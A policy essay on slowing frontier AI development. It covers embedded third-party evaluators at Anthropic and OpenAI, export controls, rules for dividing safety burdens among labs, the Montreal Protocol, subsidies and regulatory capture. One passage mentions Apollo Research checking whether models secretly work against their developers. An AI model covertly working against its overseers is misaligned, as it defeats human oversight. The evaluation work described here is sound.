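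Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six Independent Evaluators Move In at Anthropic", 2026) reports that the company can require them to leave out certain sensitive details but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

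Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The programme that the company announced on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
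| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

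Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by MPR News, 2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise.

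The other signatories of the White House accord have promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, who may see far less than someone with an employee's access.

### What the evaluators have been able to check

The best test so far is METR's 11-week study, between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

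METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

This access also revealed uncertainty that the public could not see. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. This small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's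 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Rivals learned METR's verdict but saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. As with arms inspections, the information that would prove compliance could also help a competitor. A trusted evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing only its conclusions, and METR is well placed to do so because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the developer's rivals then have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

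Reports can also arrive too late. GovAI recommends that evaluators publish at least every quarter, but a lab that began breaking a 60-day waiting period just after one report could gain the full 60 days before the next. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but for a broken speed limit it would prolong the violator's advantage. Evaluators would need a way to raise an alarm immediately, which GovAI recommends.

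OpenAI's four assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than the company's speed. Even a thorough study of one training run could not rule out a second, hidden run. To verify a shared limit on speed, evaluators would need to account for all of a developer's computing power.

### Rivals beyond the reach of the law

Even perfect monitoring of American companies would leave some of their competitors outside the rule. A US law can bind companies that do business in the United States, and allies can pass similar laws, but these laws can't bind a Chinese lab that trains its models in China and doesn't need Western customers.

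Open-weight models leave another gap, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. A law that delays the use of a new model for AI research would therefore be almost impossible to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded copy privately. The two gaps overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lag between developers' internal models could be longer or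 shorter.

If American developers lost a full day of progress for each day of delay while their rivals continued as before, their lead would shrink as follows:

| Delay | Lead left out of 90 days | Lead left in cybersecurity, out of about 195 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 76 days | 181 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | None | 105 days |

The waiting periods that Amodei has proposed or adopted would apply to each major new model, so their effects could add up, although researchers could still make some progress with older models. Lifland's estimates imply that, with a wait of 60 to 90 days, a three-month lead would last until AI fully automates AI research, but not until it automates nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait, about two months of the lead would remain at that later point.

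This arithmetic probably overstates the loss. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods, and some train their models on the leaders' outputs, so they may slow down when the leaders do. The lead could also grow by then if AI speeds up research most at the companies with the best models. But a three-month lead on benchmarks may be shorter in some dangerous skill that the benchmarks do not measure.

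Rivals outside the rule may also make the developers it covers less willing to stop. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the technology stays dangerous after development ends. Firms that already face a high risk then have less future profit to protect, so they race for longer. If Chinese or open-weight models created a similar lasting danger, American developers might see less benefit in restraint.

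### Export controls and a deal with China

Amodei wants democratic countries to slow their own companies while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and seeks China's cooperation on safety. He rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The chip controls are meant to protect the lead that slowing down would use up.

The United States tightened its chip export controls on November 19, 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese labs had used foreign data centres to get round the ban on importing such chips. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year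 or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If losing access halved Moonshot's rate of progress, the company would gain only about 30 days on a rival that paused for 60 days.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that a domestic slowdown can last long enough, because they think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under their plan, if China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

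Amodei's own figures lend this view some support. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but even one year is four times the three-month lead. Without a deal, the United States could gain that much time only if chip controls widened its lead considerably or if it was willing to fall behind. His plan is more convincing for a delay of weeks or a few months.

Others may object that any slowdown would give China the lead. China could sign an agreement and break it in secret, and a small advantage could grow quickly once AI builds better AI. This objection is serious against a 90-day delay by the United States alone, but much weaker against a 14-day wait, which uses less than a sixth of the lead, or an agreement that both countries could verify. A lead also doesn't protect anyone if the leader's own AI causes the disaster. Defenders of speed can answer that a careless rival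 might cause the same disaster a few months later even if the leader avoids it, so the dispute depends largely on whether China would slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. If it does, an American pause would be a way of stopping first, and it would make sense if China was likely enough to follow and could quickly see that the pause was real. The United States would risk less than a firm in the model that stops for good, because it could resume.

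Chip controls could make China either less or more willing to accept a deal. They might persuade Beijing that Washington wants victory rather than safety, which would reduce the trust that a deal needs. But pressure can also lead a rival to negotiate. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted a ban on intermediate-range missiles only after the United States had deployed its own in Europe.

In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline could help the two governments handle an accident, but each would report only what it chose to, so neither could rely on it to learn that the other had broken a limit on training.

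## Ways to divide an unequal burden

Even if inspectors could catch every violation and the law covered every rival, developers would still disagree about how much each should give up, because a rule that treats them equally in one respect treats them unequally in another. Rival states had the same argument over equal cuts, equal ceilings and frozen ratios. A hypothetical case with three AI labs shows how much the choice of rule matters.

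### Five rules for three labs

At its present pace, the leading lab will reach a dangerous capability in 12 months. A follower will reach it in 15 months and a small entrant in 24. Their yearly revenues are $20 billion, $10 billion and $200 million. The leader and the follower each put 50% of their computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The entrant has few customers, so its split is 85%, 5% and 10%.

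One lab will win a large prize, but there is a 40% chance that a catastrophe will destroy it. The formula in Gan's race model turns the three finishing dates into chances of winning. With the same contest sensitivity as in his main case, the leader has a 45% chance, the follower 36% and the entrant 18%. Lawmakers are considering five rules:

- Same delay: every lab waits two months.
- Same share: every lab raises safety research to 25% of its computing power and takes the extra from capability research.
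- Same standard: every lab must show that its risk is below a fixed limit, however much work that takes. The leader needs six months. The follower needs four because it can copy the leader's published methods, and the entrant, which arrives last, needs one.
- Size threshold: labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue wait two months, and smaller labs do not wait.
- Heavier duties for the leader: the leader waits four months, the follower two, and the entrant does not wait.

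| Rule | Months to finish (leader, follower, entrant) | Chance of the prize | Who loses most position | Chance of avoiding catastrophe at which that lab accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 15, 24 | 45%, 36%, 18% | | |
| Same delay | 14, 17, 26 | 45%, 36%, 18% | Nobody | Anything above 60% |
| Same share | 15.5, 19.4, 27.4 | 46%, 35%, 19% | Follower | 63% |
| Same standard | 18, 19, 25 | 40%, 37%, 23% | Leader | 69% |
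| Size threshold | 14, 17, 24 | 44%, 35%, 21% | Leader and follower | 62% |
| Heavier duties for the leader | 16, 17, 24 | 40%, 37%, 22% | Leader | 67% |

Without a rule, the leader has a 45% chance of winning the prize and a 60% chance that no catastrophe destroys it, so its chance of winning the prize and keeping it is about 27%. Heavier safety duties cut its chance of winning to 40%, so the leader gains only if they raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to at least 67%. This calculation counts only the prize. Including lost sales and the cost of the safety work would make every lab harder to satisfy.

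The entrant may refuse a delay even if it is the same length for every company. If its cash lasts 25 months, for example, a delay from month 24 to month 26 would stop it from finishing. A different kind of delay would hurt the leader most. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. By then the leader would probably be selling the model, so rivals could use it too if the terms of sale allowed it, and the leader would no longer have the best research assistant to itself. The proposal may also win over people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, because on their view the restriction would barely slow companies down.

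Under the same-share rule, the follower stays as far behind in capability as before but takes longer to cover the distance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a formula in which halving the share for capability research slows it to about 71% of its former pace. Cutting that share from 50% to 30% would therefore slow both the leader and the follower to 77% of their former pace, and the lead would grow from 3 months to 3.9. The AI Futures Project proposes a much stricter division, with at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety. If capability research got the remaining 5%, the leader would need about 38 months and the follower 47.

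The customer minimum would be worse for the entrant, which has customers for only a tenth of its computing power. It would have to find more customers quickly, rent out its chips or leave most of them idle.

Where a lab gets the extra computing power for safety also matters. If the leader and follower take it from customers, they lose sales but still finish in 12 and 15 months. The entrant has too few customers to do this. Gan compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research, for a single lab with a deadline standing in for its rivals. In his main scenario, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. But he finds that the lab gives up less by taking it from capability research once that research uses more than about 64% of its computing power. One frontier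 lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers.

Holding every lab to the same standard has the least predictable effect. If the leader kept its safety methods secret, the follower might need 8 months instead of 4 to meet the standard, and the entrant 12 instead of 1. The leader's chance of winning the prize would then rise to 51%, and the entrant's would fall to 13%. The entrant would refuse the standard unless it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 83%. A standard therefore gives the leader a reason to hide safety research that would protect everyone, unless the law also requires labs to publish it.

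The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks a limit on risk would be the best rule if assessors could apply it well, because it would reward companies for anything that makes AI safer. Its example limit averages roughly 1% per company per month, compared with the roughly 2.6% at full speed implied by its other figures (a 75% risk over 18 months with three companies). It warns that assessors have to rely on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing power are harder to abuse in this way.

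A size threshold protects the entrant, but a lab that crosses it takes on the full cost at once. If the threshold is $500 million in revenue and compliance costs $50 million a year, a lab with revenue of $499 million pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays about a tenth of its revenue. Some labs would stay small on purpose or split in two. A revenue threshold can also exempt a lab with a dangerous model, since a lab may have a powerful model before it has many customers.

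The case for placing heavier duties on the leader is that its models are the most dangerous and it is best able to wait. Cimpeanu and colleagues add an argument from computer simulations in which developers copy successful competitors. Unsafe development became less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and the researchers suggest that rules for an influential minority could change how the others behave. Real rivals, however, may exploit the leader's restraint instead of copying it. A lab close to first place would also have a reason to hide its progress, because taking the lead would bring heavier duties. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, and a leader with unique duties would have the strongest reason to do so.

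### Paying the lab that loses

A side payment could make some of these rules acceptable to all the labs, as it did when two labs had unequal costs. Suppose that heavier duties for the leader raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 60% to 65%, which is too small an improvement for the leader to accept them. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, the leader loses about $10 billion in expected value, while the follower gains $26 billion and the entrant $33 billion. The other two could compensate the leader and still gain.

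But the entrant and the follower don't have the money to pay. The entrant earns $200 million a year, and $10 billion is the follower's entire revenue. The labs would need a government to pay, or a contract to share the prize after one of them wins it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement to combine unequal duties with payments. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

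Industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. Because they all cut by the same percentage, their relative positions stayed roughly the same. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The treaty thus placed the heaviest obligations on the countries that had done most of the damage.

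China and India expected to need millions of refrigerators, and they stayed out at first because a grace period alone did not satisfy them. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of compliance in developing ones. If a factory costs $10 million when its refrigerators use CFCs and $12 million when they don't, the fund can cover the $2 million difference. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

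The treaty also made staying out expensive. Members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits were central to the treaty's success. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, which gave them a stronger reason to join.

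Some CFC producers came to support limits too. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. American producers had lost most of their spray-can market to a national ban in 1978 and feared further limits that would not bind their European rivals. A common rule removed that danger. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes, which cost more and would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this commercial interest helps explain DuPont's support. European producers, who had less to gain from a quick change, resisted longer.

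Large AI labs could pay for entrants' safety tests through something like the Multilateral Fund, and a refusal to sell chips or cloud computing to labs outside an agreement would resemble the trade limits. But CFCs were a much easier problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the country $21 billion over many decades and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted. AI developers have no such estimate, and they can't sell a substitute for a more capable model the way DuPont could sell one for CFCs.

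Grace periods are also riskier for AI than they were for ozone protection. Damage to the ozone layer accumulated gradually, so letting poorer countries use small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals for ten more years did limited harm. A single exempt lab with a sufficiently powerful model could cause the catastrophe that all the others were trying to prevent.

### Subsidies that can make a race safer or more dangerous

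A government could instead make computing power cheaper for selected labs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning. Any lab can cause a disaster in the main version of the model, but only the winner can in another version.

When the labs are identical, a higher price makes them safer only if

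$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power a lab devotes to it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a lab with odds of 4 to 1 against causing a disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is one half, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1. If θ is 2, they worsen to about 2.8 to 1, because the stronger model creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. Cheap computing power for everyone is therefore helpful when θ is one half but harmful when it is 2.

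A large enough subsidy for one lab can bring the risk close to zero, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk, since the rivals can still compete and may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues add that the result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that values faster progress for its own sake may keep racing after its rivals have dropped out.

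When one lab is better than the other at turning computing power into performance, and safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, subsidising the stronger lab works best in the model. In the three-lab case, that would mean giving public money to the leader, which the follower and the entrant would surely oppose. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, giving no subsidy is safer than giving either lab a moderate one.

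Subsidising the more careful lab works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other lab greatly underestimates how hard safety is. But if the labs differ only in how much a disaster would harm them, subsidising the less worried lab is often safer. The subsidy relieves the pressure on that lab to cut corners, while the more worried lab will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of inputs, so there may be exceptions among the combinations they did not test.

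All these subsidies lower the price of computing power for any purpose, so a lab can spend the savings on racing. A subsidy for safety research alone would avoid this if auditors could tell safety work from capability work. The AI Futures Project doubts that they can, and proposes that labs publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A lab that secretly used the computing power meant for this research to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, suggests incentives that would apply only once automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Labs could then move resources into safety or into serving customers.

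### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause as a way to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. A developer that signs it pledges to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Because it pays only if it earns such profits, even an entrant with little cash can sign. Bova and colleagues showed that such a pledge can make a race safer, and also examined which developers would join.

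A leader can benefit from a clause that gives away part of the prize even if it already knows that it is ahead. For example, a leader might choose 50% safety without a clause and value donated money at 60% of money it keeps. In the model, its best clause gives away 62.5% of the prize. The leader then values the prize at only 75% of its original value, but the smaller prize reduces the pressure to cut corners enough for the leader to choose full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

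A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway would refuse to sign the clause, because it gains nothing from giving money away. Its refusal could block the clause, which Bova and colleagues assume takes effect only once every competitor has signed. They also note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect. The clause could then be impossible to enforce in the situation it was designed for.

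The money goes to good causes, not to the labs that slowed down. A leading lab that accepted a longer delay would have more reason to sign if the eventual winner also owed it a share.

### Experiments with richer and poorer players

People may reject a division that seems unfair, so payoffs alone do not determine which division they will accept. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested this in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011) with groups of six students. Each student began with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept their remaining money. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that all six would lose it.

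A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 from everybody each time. In others it took €4 from three players and nothing from the rest, so the free choices began with three players at €28 and three at €40. In half of the groups, players could also announce how much they intended to give, although nothing held them to it. The number of groups that reached the target was:

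| | Equal start | Unequal start |
|---|---|---|
| Without announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups did worse, and announcements appeared to help them most. With only ten groups of each kind, chance could explain much of these differences.

Equal contributions might fail because they gave the poorer players no gain from success. After the third round, each group still needed €84, or €14 per player. A poorer player who gave €14 would keep €14. One who gave nothing, in a group that then failed, would have a 50% chance of keeping €28, which also averages €14. The richer players, by contrast, would keep €26 by giving €14, instead of an average of €20 if they gave nothing and the group failed. If the poorer players gave €8 each and the richer ones €20, all six would finish with €20, and the whole gain would go to the poorer players. Both sides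 gain only if the poorer players give between €8 and €14 each. In the groups that succeeded, richer players tended to give more, which reduced the inequality, and it helped when they signalled early that they would.

Unequal exposure to the danger may be an even greater obstacle. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) varied both wealth and risk in a similar game, and reported in *Combined Inequality in Wealth and Risk Leads to Disaster in the Climate Change Game* that groups did badly when the rich faced less risk. A leading lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' might be in that position.

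The students played for small sums, and a computer had arbitrarily made some of them richer. The leader of an AI race would say it had earned its position, and might feel less obliged to pay more. The students also knew exactly how much they needed to raise, whereas AI developers don't know how much safety work is enough, so each can claim it has already done its part.

### When a uniform cost helps the incumbent

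In all these examples a rule's supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, but a company may also support a rule because it hurts competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided that it raises competitors' costs by enough more. Competitors then have to charge higher prices or sell less, so the company can raise its own price. It doesn't need to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards that may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

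Suppose a safety rule adds $2 per customer to the leader's costs and $6 per customer to those of smaller labs. The leader then makes $1 more on each customer it keeps if prices rise by $3, but $1 less if they rise by only $1. Fixed costs, such as a yearly audit, suit a leader trying to profit from its rivals' higher costs, because they add more per customer at small labs.

Regulatory capture is the broader term for an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. David Sacks raised this possibility in September, then made the charge against Amodei's November 2026 proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks added that such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

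Other critics distrust the companies making the proposals but don't oppose regulation itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company proposing a slowdown is the one winning the race. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that calls for pacing may be sincere but that a slower pace would also help the frontier labs strategically. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

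The usual reply is that thresholds spare small firms. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Parekh describes Amodei's principles as rules for frontier AI companies. A business that adapts a small model would pay nothing under such a law, as long as the law did not define it as a frontier company. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of laws and bills, finds that states and countries disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

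Thresholds do not protect a company just above the line. A $50 million compliance cost would be 0.25% of revenue for a leader with $20 billion but 5% for a challenger with $1 billion. The challenger is also a more serious competitor than a tiny start-up, so a leader that wanted to weaken its rivals could happily support exempting the smallest. Raising the threshold would protect the challenger but leave more of the dangerous models outside the law. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have also long worried about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

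### Telling a protective rule from a self-serving one

A company's motives for proposing a rule are a poor guide to whether the rule protects the public. DuPont probably expected to profit from the limits on CFCs, but those limits still helped save the ozone layer. A sincere company can also propose a rule that severely harms its competitors and prevents no accidents. It is more useful to ask how each duty affects the danger and the company's competitive position.

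Sacks's argument applies to the risk assessments and audits in the November proposals, because these have large fixed costs. It applies much less to the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, because the wait requires no large staff and most burdens the lab with the best unreleased model. A leader that only wanted to burden smaller rivals would do better to ask for audits without a wait. A wait can still help the leader by keeping the labs in their current order, so the main risk of unfair treatment is to the follower.

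The amount of detail in a proposal can also reveal its priorities. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had described this override in far more detail than the danger thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Developers would get relief from state laws at once, but the protection depended on institutions that did not exist yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, Anthropic asks for a narrower override that lets states regulate matters outside the federal safety rules, such as consumer protection.

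A company that adopts a measure before the law requires it may, like OpenAI with SB 53, gain when its rivals have to pay for it too. Its response to a change that keeps the protection but removes its advantage would reveal more about its motives. For example, large labs could finance a fund that pays for smaller labs' audits, as the Multilateral Fund pays for factories to stop using CFCs. If 50 small labs each needed a $4 million audit, the total would be $200 million, or 1% of the leader's revenue in the invented case. A leader that wanted the audits for safety should be willing to pay that. If it supported the audits but fought the fund, critics would have a much stronger case that it wanted the advantage.
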